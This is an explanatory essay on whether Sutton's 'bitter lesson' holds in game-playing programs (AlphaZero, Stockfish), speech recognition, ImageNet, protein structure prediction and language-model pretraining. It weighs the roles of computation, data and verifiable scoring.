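
1. For each position, the network produces a probability $p$ for every move and a forecast $v$ of the result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
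2. A tree search uses these numbers to explore the most promising continuations. The share of its attention that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, which are usually better than $p$ because the search has looked ahead.
3. The program chooses its moves from $\pi$, for both sides, until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$.
4. Training brings $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to $z$, and the improved network plays the next games.

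Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a,$$

where the sum runs over the legal moves $a$. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second is a prediction loss of the kind that language models use, except that the program's own search supplies the answers.

According to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college (2024), the training took about three days and 4.9 million games, with 1,600 simulated continuations and roughly 0.4 seconds for each move. If a game lasts about 200 moves, that is twelve years of computing time, so some 1,500 games must have been running at once. Determining the winners took almost no computation. In the earlier cost formula, $h$ was close to zero and $c$ made up nearly the whole cost, which is when cheaper computation helps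 most.

AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. According to a summary of *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), it ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, while the older program used 48. The rules were the same, and AlphaGo Zero won because it had a better training method. Anyone who credits computation must therefore mean the computation used in training, not in play.

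In December 2017 DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi, calling the program AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) contrasts it with earlier chess programs, which people could not adapt to other problems without a lot of work. According to chess24, AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours and overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four. But it used 5,000 TPUs to play the training games, Scientific American reported. Daylen Yang, a Stockfish contributor, told the magazine that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, provided that someone had that many chips.

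In its first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, critics objected to the playing conditions and to a possible hardware advantage. DeepMind (2018) published the results of a longer match, in which Stockfish had 44 processor cores, the same as in a recent computer championship, and three hours per game. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the other 839. It took about 57% of the available points, a clear but not crushing win.

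AlphaZero also examined far fewer positions than hand-crafted engines. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told VentureBeat that it needed about a thousandth as much brute-force calculation. Deep Blue had relied on fast search during the game, while most of AlphaZero's computation went into learning an evaluation function beforehand. Tesauro had described TD-Gammon in the same way.

### What DeepMind built in

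DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that its programmers had built in a good deal:

- They gave it the rules and a representation of the board.
- They programmed the tree search, which the system did not learn.
- They used convolutional layers, which help a network to recognise the same pattern in different parts of the board.
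- For Go, they told it that rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference. They left this out for chess, where it would be false.

Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick actions. He argued that AlphaGo Zero did better at Go partly because of its additional structure. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and not reported the failure, but he offered no evidence.

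The list is accurate and refutes the phrase "blank slate", but it is weaker evidence against the bitter lesson. Tree search is an example of the search that Sutton recommends, and he accepts convolution. The symmetries are real knowledge about Go, but AlphaZero played all three games without them. DeepMind's later program MuZero didn't have the rules for how a move changes the board. It learned to predict the consequences that mattered, and matched AlphaZero in all three games.

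Marcus has a stronger point about how far the result generalises. Success at Go, chess and shogi supports using the same methods for other two-player, zero-sum games with no hidden information or randomness, but it is much weaker evidence about anything else.

Marcus mentions the rules as one item among several, but they include the condition for winning, which all of these systems were given in some form. MuZero still received the result of each game, and even the Atari system, which had the least built in, received the score. Marcus also notes that AlphaGo Zero might have to train from scratch to play a version of Go in which the aim is to lose. A human player could try that immediately. The network's knowledge of good moves depended entirely on the score its programmers had given it.

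### Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers develop, is a disputed example. Its search resembles Deep Blue's, and until 2020 it also evaluated positions as Deep Blue did, with a formula that experts built from chess concepts.

Stockfish's developers also had an outcome score, and they used it on a large scale. Volunteers lend their computers to a testing system called Fishtest, which makes a modified version play the current one tens of thousands of times to show whether a change helps. People only had to think of the changes, because the games tested them. This approach was still producing progress. According to the Stockfish team, version 11, the last release without a neural network, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had famously lost a match. (Elo measures playing strength, and a 100-point advantage means scoring about 64% of the match points.) The gain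 includes improvements to the search, but it suggests that hand-built evaluation was still improving too.

The network still made Stockfish much stronger. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in 60,000 fast games on a single processor thread, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version with the hand-written formula. A second test gave each side more time and eight threads, with a similar result.

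| Date | Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2020 | The developers add the network as an option | 92.8 and 89.5 Elo stronger than the hand-written evaluation |
| July 2023 | They delete the hand-written evaluation from the code | 1.7 to 2.4 Elo weaker, in three tests of 100,000 games |
| February 2024 | They release version 16.1, the first without it | Up to 27 Elo stronger than version 16 |
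| 2026 | They release version 19 | Up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18 |

The network is an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE. A chess move changes the positions of only one or two pieces, so the program can recompute only the affected part of the network and run it on an ordinary processor. Stockfish with the network still examined only about half as many positions per second as before, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, but it judged each position well enough to more than make up for the lost speed.

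The developers kept the old formula for three more years, using it for positions in which one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough estimate was good enough. They had also hoped it might suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but this "did not materialize", according to the deletion note reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. When they deleted the formula, it made up about a quarter of the program's code and contributed roughly 2 Elo.

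AlphaZero learned to forecast value from the results of games, but Stockfish's first network learned to reproduce evaluations from a search of moderate depth. At first, that search still relied on the hand-written formula. The network could outperform the formula because it learned to give, without searching, evaluations similar to those the formula produced after several moves of lookahead. Stockfish could then search further using these better evaluations.

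Chess programmers can mix this proxy score with the actual result. In a discussion titled *NNUE — Newbie Questions* (2022), the programmer of the engine Arasan explained the setting that controls the mixture. The target for each position is in effect

$$T = \lambda s + (1-\lambda) z,$$

where $s$ is the engine's evaluation, converted into an expected result, and $z$ is what happened in the game. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in Tesauro's formula.) With $\lambda = 0.75$, a position that the engine rated at 0.7 and the player went on to win has a target of 0.775. He used 0.75 for Arasan and believed that recent versions of Stockfish used 1, in which case the results of games would have no direct effect on the training. They would still matter afterwards, because the developers choose among finished networks by having them play each other.

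Later networks learned from a better source, the chess program Leela, which had learned the game by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The Stockfish team trained the network in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. Those scores derive from the results of Leela's own games, so the training targets no longer come from the human formula, which is also gone from Stockfish's code.

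Drew Breunig argues in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* that Stockfish undermines the bitter lesson. He regards Leela as the true example of the lesson, since it learned from an enormous number of games. In his view, Stockfish's developers rejected the idea that bigger is better. They put a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best inside a conventional program, which beat Leela and can run on a phone.

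Breunig is right that a small network with a fast search beat a much larger one. This would refute a claim that only network size matters, but Sutton's essay is about general methods that use computation. Stockfish uses a lot of computation, both in its search and in its training, for which Leela's network scores billions of positions. Its learned network also outperformed the code people had written to judge positions, as Sutton would have predicted. Breunig attributes the technique to Leela, but Stockfish's developers trace their network's design to shogi programs.

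Stockfish still uses some human knowledge. For version 19, the developers designed new inputs that describe pairs of pawns. They also adjust the search by hand, using Fishtest to decide what to keep. Stockfish is therefore a very successful counterexample to the bitter lesson if the lesson means that researchers should stop contributing ideas about a domain. But the lesson could also mean that such ideas eventually do worse than learning at the same job, and the history of Stockfish's evaluation function is one of the clearest confirmations of that.

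### The same score, with different methods

The rules for winning stayed the same throughout, so they don't explain well when learned evaluation took over. TD-Gammon's 200,000 games required very roughly 200 million position estimates, assuming 55 moves per game and 20 alternatives to compare at each move. AlphaGo Zero's training required about 1.6 trillion, several thousand times as many, from a much larger network. This increase in computation is a more natural explanation for the long wait between the two systems.

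Computation doesn't explain everything either. AlphaGo Zero defeated AlphaGo with fewer chips, and Stockfish improved by about 90 Elo on the same processors when its developers adopted a network that ran efficiently on them. In both cases, the developers had found a better way to use the computation. The compute-and-data reading is compatible with this, because Sutton includes clever algorithms among the methods he favours, but then growth in computation doesn't fully explain any particular win.

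Self-play couldn't have worked without the final result. Suppose DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero with a coin toss in place of the game's result, $z$. The network would have learned that every position is about even. The search would then have had no basis for choosing one move over another, and the network would have learned to imitate its arbitrary choices. Even five billion games would not have helped.

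The verifiability reading is right about self-play, but this doesn't show that every general method needs an outcome score. Neurogammon learned a good deal by predicting experts' moves, and the first Stockfish network learned from a proxy for the outcome. We also can't learn from games what would happen if a general method had plenty of computation and data but nobody could tell who had won, because games include no such case.

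Self-play needs a way to generate new games as well as a way to score them. Tesauro pointed out that a computer can simulate whole backgammon games and so produce unlimited experience, whereas a program that learns to trade shares may have only a fixed set of past prices. Profit is a clear score, but the program can't rerun last year's market to see how other traders would have reacted to its orders.

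## Speech, images and protein structure, where the answers are known

A chess program can determine who won by applying the rules, but there are no equivalent rules for checking a speech recogniser's output. Somebody has to transcribe the recording first, so that a program can compare the output with the transcript. Labelled photographs and laboratory measurements of proteins provide reference answers in the same way. Once people have produced an answer, checking further attempts against it takes almost no extra work.

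The earlier cost formula needs an extra term for this. If a laboratory buys the answers to $Q$ questions at a price of $k$ each and then makes $N$ attempts at them, it spends

$$B = Qk + N(c+h),$$

where $c$ and $h$ are again the costs of computing and scoring one attempt. In a game, $k$ is zero because the rules supply a result for every new game. Where people supply the answers, cheaper computation buys more attempts at the old questions but no new questions. This matters because a network that has seen the same thousand photographs ten thousand times may label all of them correctly and still fail on the next one. Researchers therefore keep some answers back and use them only for testing.

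Prediction losses and outcome scores are also harder to distinguish in recognition tasks, because the user wants the correct prediction itself, such as the transcript of a new recording. By contrast, correctly predicting the next word of a business plan doesn't make the business succeed.

### The speech contest of the 1970s

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell proposed a five-year speech programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the targets. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an artificial grammar. It should misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. A sentence counted as understood if the system extracted the right request, even if it got a word wrong.

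The speech researcher Wayne Lea later compiled the results of the four finalists:

| System | Builder | Test sentences | Misunderstood | Average choice of next word | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 184 | 5% | 33 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 22 | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 33 or 46 | 85 |
| HWIM | Bolt Beranek and Newman | 124 | 56% | 196 | 500 |
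| SDC system | System Development Corporation | 54 | 76% | 105 | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets, but the table is a poor guide to which method was best because the teams didn't take the same test. HWIM, for example, answered questions about travel planning in a language that allowed about six times as many words at each point as Harpy's did. The samples were also tiny, so an error rate of 9% on 22 sentences means only two mistakes.

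The record doesn't quite support Sutton's account of this contest as an early case of the bitter lesson. He says that some entrants relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, that others used hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and needed much more computation, and that the statistical methods won. But the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* names Harpy as the winner, and Harpy was not a statistical system in Sutton's sense.

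Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie Mellon in April 1974, did use a hidden Markov model. Reddy reports that over a range of tasks it got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, the university's earlier knowledge-based system, and took five to ten times as long. Sutton would have expected this. But Bruce Lowerre then studied both systems to find out which design choices mattered, and used his findings to build Harpy. According to his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), Harpy kept Dragon's single network of every permitted sentence but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. People wrote rules for how sounds change where two words meet, and a program partly automated the extraction of templates for individual sounds from recordings.

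Harpy also searched more selectively than Dragon, which followed every path through the network. Harpy followed only the paths whose scores were close to the best so far, typically about 3% of the network at each step. Reddy drew a lesson nearly opposite to Sutton's, calling the project one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

Sutton has some support, though. Frederick Jelinek ran IBM's speech group, which attended the DARPA meetings but didn't compete. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) calls Dragon clearly the best of the recognisers and Harpy the best of the rest. But he gives no figures, and he describes the test sentences as questions about navy ships, whereas Harpy's task was document retrieval, so he may have confused two programmes. Reddy later grouped the systems differently. In *A Historical Perspective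 of Speech Recognition*, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) put Harpy in the same family as Dragon and the later Sphinx systems because all of them looked for the best interpretation of the whole sentence at once. Hearsay relied instead on separate expert modules that exchanged suggestions.

On that grouping, Sutton is right about the kind of design that won in 1976, but he dates the success of statistical methods about a decade too early. Hidden Markov models came to dominate in the 1980s, after researchers had found better training methods and much more speech data.

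### Training on transcribed speech

IBM had an unusual reason for starting its speech group in 1972. According to Jelinek, the company worried that computers would become so powerful that nobody would need better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing. The group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recorded sound $A$, the recogniser looks for the words

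$$\hat W = \arg\max_W P(A\mid W)\,P(W).$$

The acoustic model $P(A\mid W)$ measures how likely the words $W$ are to produce the sound $A$, and the language model $P(W)$ measures how likely anyone is to say those words. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound almost the same, so the acoustic model gives them similar scores, but after "a bowl of" the language model gives "ice cream" a much higher probability.

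A hidden Markov model represents a word as a chain of states, each standing for a sound or part of a sound. Every ten milliseconds or so, the current state produces a measurement of the sound, and the model either stays in that state or moves to the next. The states are "hidden" because a recording contains only the measurements. A transcript shows that the speaker said "no", but it doesn't show where the *n* stopped and the *o* began. The training procedure gets round this by repeating three steps:

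1. It starts with rough guesses about what each state sounds like and how long it lasts.
2. For every slice of the recording, it calculates the probability that each state in the transcript's chain produced it.
3. It recalculates what each state sounds like, weighting each slice by those probabilities, and returns to step 2.

Suppose one slice has a measurement of 2 and belongs to the *n* with probability 0.9, and another has a measurement of 6 and belongs to it with probability 0.3. If there were no other slices, the new average for *n* would be

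$$\frac{0.9 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 6}{0.9 + 0.3} = 3.$$

A full round never lowers the probability the model assigns to the recordings, so the fit improves until it settles. The method saves a great deal of labour because a typist who knows no phonetics can supply the transcript, whereas marking the boundaries of every sound requires an expert and much more time.

What training improves here is a prediction loss. The usual test is different. The word error rate counts the words that a recogniser substitutes, deletes or inserts, and divides the total by the number of words in the transcript:

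$$\text{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{n}.$$

If somebody says "the train leaves at noon" and the recogniser writes "the rain leaves noon", it has made one substitution and one deletion in five words, an error rate of 40%. Huang and colleagues describe how, since the late 1980s, researchers have also trained models on measures closer to this error count.

The language model didn't need transcripts, because IBM built it by counting how often each word followed each pair of words in ordinary text. A linguist in the group had promised to "make a little grammar" instead, but never did. Rogers's ICLR Blogposts slides repeat the joke attributed to Jelinek that his recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. In Jelinek's own, less hostile account, the group was "sure" that grammar would beat simple word counts, and it commissioned a large collection of parsed sentences to prove it. Jelinek wanted quantity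 more than quality, so native speakers without linguistic training did the parsing, on the theory that their mistakes would cancel out. But information about parts of speech didn't help predict words. Some more elaborate models did help, though not enough to justify the complication once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. This is much better evidence for the bitter lesson than the 1976 contest, because people who wanted linguistic knowledge to work tried it and measured the result.

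### Shared tests and small improvements

Several scholars think that how researchers organised their scoring did more for progress than any particular method. The linguist Mark Liberman gives the best-known version of this argument in his obituary of Jelinek, *Fred Jelinek* (2010). In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had accused speech researchers of building elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything. Liberman argues that IBM answered this accusation by comparing methods on fixed data with an automatic score. Charles Wayne adopted the practice for a new DARPA speech programme in 1986. Every group received the same training material, and the US standards agency NIST, a neutral body, scored them all on the same test.

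Some researchers complained that two official tests a year felt like going back to kindergarten, but groups that had objected were soon testing themselves every hour. Liberman credits the method with making it easier for newcomers to join, creating a community with common goals, and giving funders evidence of gradual progress. He thinks speech recognition became usable through many small improvements over decades, without any major breakthrough.

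A shared test makes small improvements visible, which the contest of the 1970s could not do. If a recogniser gets 10% of words wrong on a test of 1,000 words, the statistical uncertainty is about one percentage point, so nobody can tell whether a change that gained half a point was real. With 100,000 words the uncertainty falls to about a tenth of a point. (Both figures assume that mistakes occur independently.)

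Somebody had to pay for the data. TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences with detailed transcriptions, appeared on CD-ROM in 1988, and *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that it already had the now-standard split into training and test material. In *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (2022), Cieri, Liberman and colleagues recall that the Linguistic Data Consortium began in 1992 because a lack of shareable data was holding the field back.

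In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho generalises the argument, attributing rapid progress in machine learning to the combination of shared data, shared code and competitive challenges with a public ranking. He thinks deep learning usually gets too much credit. In scored challenges, older techniques had already improved from poor to human-level performance on fingerprints, faces and other kinds of data. If deep learning had never become popular, he argues, similar investment in another technique would have produced similar gains.

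These accounts support the verifiability reading in one respect, because they describe a field that had plenty of clever ideas but improved reliably only after it had a trustworthy score. However, it was researchers who used the score to guide their work. A hundred groups testing themselves every hour produce fewer scores in a year than a chess program gets in minutes of self-play, and people read most of them. Researchers who wrote rules by hand received the same scores, yet *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) holds that DARPA's framework encouraged the move from symbolic AI to machine learning. One plausible reason is that each task came with far more worked examples than an expert could read.

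Huang and colleagues put more weight on resources. They call statistical learning, supported by computing power and massive training data, the most significant driving force. Between 1976 and 2014, the available speech grew by several orders of magnitude to thousands of hours, and the text to trillions of words.

The move to deep neural networks is a cleaner test, because it happened on data that already existed. In 2011 Frank Seide and two colleagues at Microsoft replaced the part of a Markov-model recogniser that matches sounds to states with a deep network. Both versions learned from the same 309 hours of transcribed telephone calls, and the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. The labels and the scoring method had not changed. The network needed far more computation to train, and graphics processors had made this practical. Researchers also went back to simpler descriptions of the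 sound, since the network could learn features that engineers used to design.

More recent work has reduced the need for transcripts. The blogger Nottingham cites wav2vec 2.0, which Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, as an example of the bitter lesson. The program hides stretches of a recording and learns to pick the missing piece out from decoys, so it can train on untranscribed speech. After 53,000 hours of this training, it needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8% on clear recordings of people reading aloud. People still had to transcribe the test recordings, but almost all of the learning came from a prediction loss on raw sound. This counts against the view that general methods need large numbers of human answers.

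### ImageNet and the result of 2012

Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began building ImageNet in 2007. They took the names of objects from WordNet, a database of English words, and collected candidate pictures from search engines. They paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to click on the pictures that showed each object. Several people had to agree before a picture was added. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part, and the collection grew to about 14 million images in some 22,000 categories.

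If three people looked at each accepted image for two seconds, it would take 23,000 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work. Checking the rejected candidates would add several times as much. This is a lot of labour for an academic project but very little per label, because recognising a dog takes no training.

The annual ImageNet contest, which started in 2010, used 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test image and failed only if none of them matched the label. It was allowed five because a photograph labelled "table" might also show a cup and a chair. The winners had error rates of about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a neural network, later called AlexNet. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives its error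 rate as 15.3%, 10.8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. It went through its 1.2 million labelled training images about 90 times, which makes about 108 million comparisons with a label. If each label cost 5 cents, an invented figure, the full set would cost 60,000 dollars, or about a twentieth of a cent per comparison in that one training run. Every other laboratory could then reuse the labels for free.

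Two contests before 2012 had provided similar labels, and the winners had used them to train classifiers on hand-designed features such as SIFT, which summarises the directions of the edges around a point in the image. The 2012 runner-up also used hand-designed features. Over three years of competition, this approach reduced the error by about two points. Sutton lists SIFT among the ideas that researchers have since discarded, and his short account of vision is more accurate than his account of the speech contest.

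AlexNet's basic design wasn't new either. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989. But with 60 million adjustable numbers, AlexNet would have memorised a collection of a few thousand pictures. Even with 1.2 million pictures, the Toronto group had to crop and mirror the images and randomly switch off parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation. They wrote that their results would improve simply by waiting for faster graphics processors and larger datasets.

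The difference between 2011 and 2012 was therefore computation and a group willing to use it. Both computation and labelled data had grown enormously since 1989, and AlexNet probably needed both. Donoho disputes the need for so much computation, citing later work showing that other designs could have produced the same jump with much less. If so, the available computation limited progress less than it appeared to, though researchers found those designs only with hindsight.

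Carefully checking the labels may also have mattered less than one would think. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a collection the size of ImageNet that researchers filled with noisy material from the web. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although their accuracies were different. If a random tenth of the test labels are wrong, for example, a perfect program scores about 90% and one that is right 80% of the time scores about 72%, so both scores are too low but the better program still ranks higher. Systematic errors would do more harm. ImageNet has some problems of this kind, and *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* lists among them a tendency for networks to rely on texture and other shortcuts that fail outside the test.

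Later networks dropped some of the structure that Sutton had been willing to keep. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut images into patches and processed them with a transformer, the design behind modern language models, instead of with convolution. As Nottingham notes, this Vision Transformer reached the best results after training on more than 300 million images. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. So convolution was useful knowledge while data was scarce, which roughly fits Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. An automatic process produced most of Google's 300 million labels, which contained many errors because nobody could have checked so many by hand.

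### Proteins and the CASP contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. The chain's sequence is easy to read, but finding the shape can take months or years. The work usually involves growing crystals of the protein and studying them with X-rays, or imaging frozen samples with an electron microscope.

The CASP contest has tested computer predictions of protein structure about every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures the laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Competitors receive only the sequences and submit their predictions before the answers come out. Nobody can therefore train on the test, which is hard to guarantee with a public collection of photographs.

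The main score, the global distance test, lays the predicted shape over the measured one as closely as possible. It then asks what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and averages the four figures:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 70. The wider limits give partial credit to a prediction with the right overall shape, so the score is more informative than a pass or fail. Researchers consider a score of about 90 comparable in accuracy to a laboratory measurement.

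For the hardest proteins, those without a known relative to copy from, the best team's median score stayed at around 40 or below in the decade up to 2016. DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold and raised that score to just under 60. Its redesigned successor, AlphaFold 2, reached 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020 and 92.4 across all the proteins tested.

CASP had by then been scoring predictions for 26 years, so the existence of a good test doesn't explain the jump. The amount of computation doesn't look like the main reason either, though Donoho complains that DeepMind arrived late in a contest that had been making steady progress, "deployed overwhelming computational resources" and took the credit. The final training of AlphaFold 2 used 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about eleven days, while AlphaZero had used 5,000 such chips to generate its chess games. DeepMind surely used much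 more computation for experiments along the way, and few universities could have matched that.

The Protein Data Bank, where laboratories deposit their measured structures, had also grown, to about 170,000 structures in 2020. Databases of sequences without structures had grown much faster, thanks to cheap DNA sequencing, and they contain indirect evidence about shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may work only if the other becomes smaller. Touching positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years, and a program can detect this by comparing thousands of related sequences. Other groups had used this idea for several years before AlphaFold.

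DeepMind also built a lot of geometry into AlphaFold 2. The system keeps an estimate of the relation between every pair of amino acids and updates these estimates in triangles, because the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The part that places the amino acids in space gives the same result however one rotates the protein. Kyle Cranmer recommended building this kind of symmetry into networks for physics. DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 with individual components removed and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy.

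Nottingham presents AlphaFold as a plain case of the bitter lesson, in which computation and scale wiped out forty years of craftsmanship. This is right about researchers' hand-written energy functions, which added up the forces between atoms to estimate how stable a candidate shape would be. AlphaFold instead learned most of what it needed from known structures. But people with a detailed understanding of the problem designed its network, so the method still drew on domain knowledge. Nottingham also acknowledges that AlphaFold depended on decades of standardised deposits in the Protein Data Bank.

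Energy functions could score any number of candidate shapes without a laboratory or a human judge, so protein folding had a scalable evaluation signal long before AlphaFold. Researchers used them to run enormous searches, some on purpose-built supercomputers and some on volunteers' home computers. But the real shape differs only slightly in energy from many wrong ones, so small errors in the formula can rank a wrong shape first. AlphaFold, which learned from 170,000 structures determined in the laboratory, did much better than searches guided by an unlimited supply of unreliable scores. This supports the verifiability reading only if that reading requires the signal to be accurate as well as scalable.

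### Less geometry, more examples

Since 2020, protein prediction has moved some way towards plainer networks. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, replaced the part that assembled the structure with a diffusion model, which starts with atoms in random positions and learns to remove the randomness step by step. Instead of building in the rule about rotation, the developers trained the network on randomly rotated examples so that it could learn the rule. They still kept the triangle updates.

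Researchers at Apple went further in 2025 with SimpleFold, which uses a largely standard transformer without triangle updates or comparisons of related sequences. It came close to AlphaFold 2 on common tests but didn't surpass it overall. The largest version has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 million structures.

Laboratories have measured only a small fraction of that number. Most of SimpleFold's training structures were predictions by earlier programs, including AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 has geometry built into its network, and SimpleFold's plain network probably absorbed some of that geometry from the predictions. SimpleFold also relied on a separate network trained to predict hidden amino acids in a huge number of protein sequences. SimpleFold shows that a plain design can represent what AlphaFold 2 learned, but not that a plain design could have learned it in 2020 from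 the structures then available.

### What the answers cost, and who paid

In each of these fields, researchers could score programs well before the methods that now dominate took over. Speech recognition had numerical targets in 1971, a decade or more before hidden Markov models prevailed and about forty years before deep networks did. The first CASP took place 24 years before AlphaFold's debut. ImageNet's contest began only two years before AlexNet, but smaller labelled collections had existed for years. An agreed score was therefore not enough. Speech recognition also needed more recordings and computation, AlexNet needed graphics processors and a large labelled set, and AlphaFold needed sequences, structures and an inventive network design.

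It is harder to say whether the score was necessary, because the labelled examples were used both to train the systems and to measure their success. ImageNet fits the compute-and-data reading as a large dataset, and the verifiability reading as 1.2 million images with known correct labels. Later systems partly separate the training data from the answers. Wav2vec 2.0 learned mostly from untranscribed speech, and SimpleFold drew on protein sequences without known structures. Both used a general method with a prediction loss on plentiful raw data to get more out of a small number of labelled examples.

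Those answers took vastly different amounts of human labour to produce. An ImageNet label took several people a few seconds each. Transcribing an hour of conversation takes a typist several hours. Repeating the work behind one entry in the Protein Data Bank would cost an estimated 100,000 dollars or so, which would put the 170,000 structures it held in 2020 at about 17 billion dollars.

Governments and companies paid that price over half a century because biologists wanted the structures for their own research, and journals came to require authors to deposit them. No AI laboratory would have paid it for a training set. General methods can therefore win even when each answer is expensive, provided that people have some other reason to produce the answers and record them in a consistent form.

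## Language models trained to predict text

AlphaFold could learn from protein structures that biologists had already determined through expensive experiments. Language models also learn from earlier human work, but on a much larger scale. In pretraining, the main stage of training, a model learns to predict text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as court judgments, recipes and arguments about football. Nobody checks whether each passage is true or helped anyone. If general methods needed a score for outcomes, pretraining should have failed, or at least stopped improving before it matched systems that researchers built by hand.

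### Scoring a guess about the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining repeats these steps:

1. The model reads a passage up to some point and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.
2. The training program looks up the token that did come next and computes the loss, $-\ln p$, from the probability $p$ that the model gave it.
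3. The program changes the model's weights slightly, in the direction that would have made $p$ larger.

Suppose the passage is "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "cup". If the model gave "cup" a probability of 0.25, the loss is

$$-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Researchers average the loss over many tokens, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A model that gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.15. Raising $e$ to that power gives the perplexity, here about 3.2, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

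A passage of 1,001 tokens contains 1,000 tests of next-token prediction, and the passage itself supplies the answers. A person who spent one second judging each of a trillion tokens would need about 139,000 years of full-time work, whereas the training program produces a trillion scores as a by-product of its calculations. In the earlier cost formula, answers and checks both cost the laboratory almost nothing, apart from the cost of collecting and filtering the text. Self-play in chess has the same advantage, but a chess program can also generate new games on demand.

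The loss rewards agreement with the record, including its mistakes. Suppose that 70% of the passages beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra a probability $q$ and Sydney the rest has an average loss of

$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. A model that was 99% sure of the right answer would have a loss of 1.39. Context reduces the problem, because a model can learn that atlases get this right more often than forum posts do, but what it learns is still who tends to write what.

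Predicting text well requires abilities that nobody specified in the training objective. For example, there are far too many multiplication problems like "17 × 24 =" to memorise, so a model that can multiply will have a lower loss than one that relies on memorised answers.

### A test of common sense

The trophy-and-suitcase test, proposed by the computer scientist Hector Levesque in 2011, allows a fairly direct comparison with hand-built knowledge. Given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a program has to decide what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer, so grammar alone cannot determine it.

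In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and had language models calculate which version was more probable. The models, trained only to predict text, got 63.7% of the answers right. The best earlier system, which combined a neural network with hand-compiled knowledge bases, got 52.8%, barely better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached about 71% in 2019 and GPT-3 about 88% in 2020. Many of the test sentences had appeared in GPT-3's training text, but its score on the others was only slightly lower.

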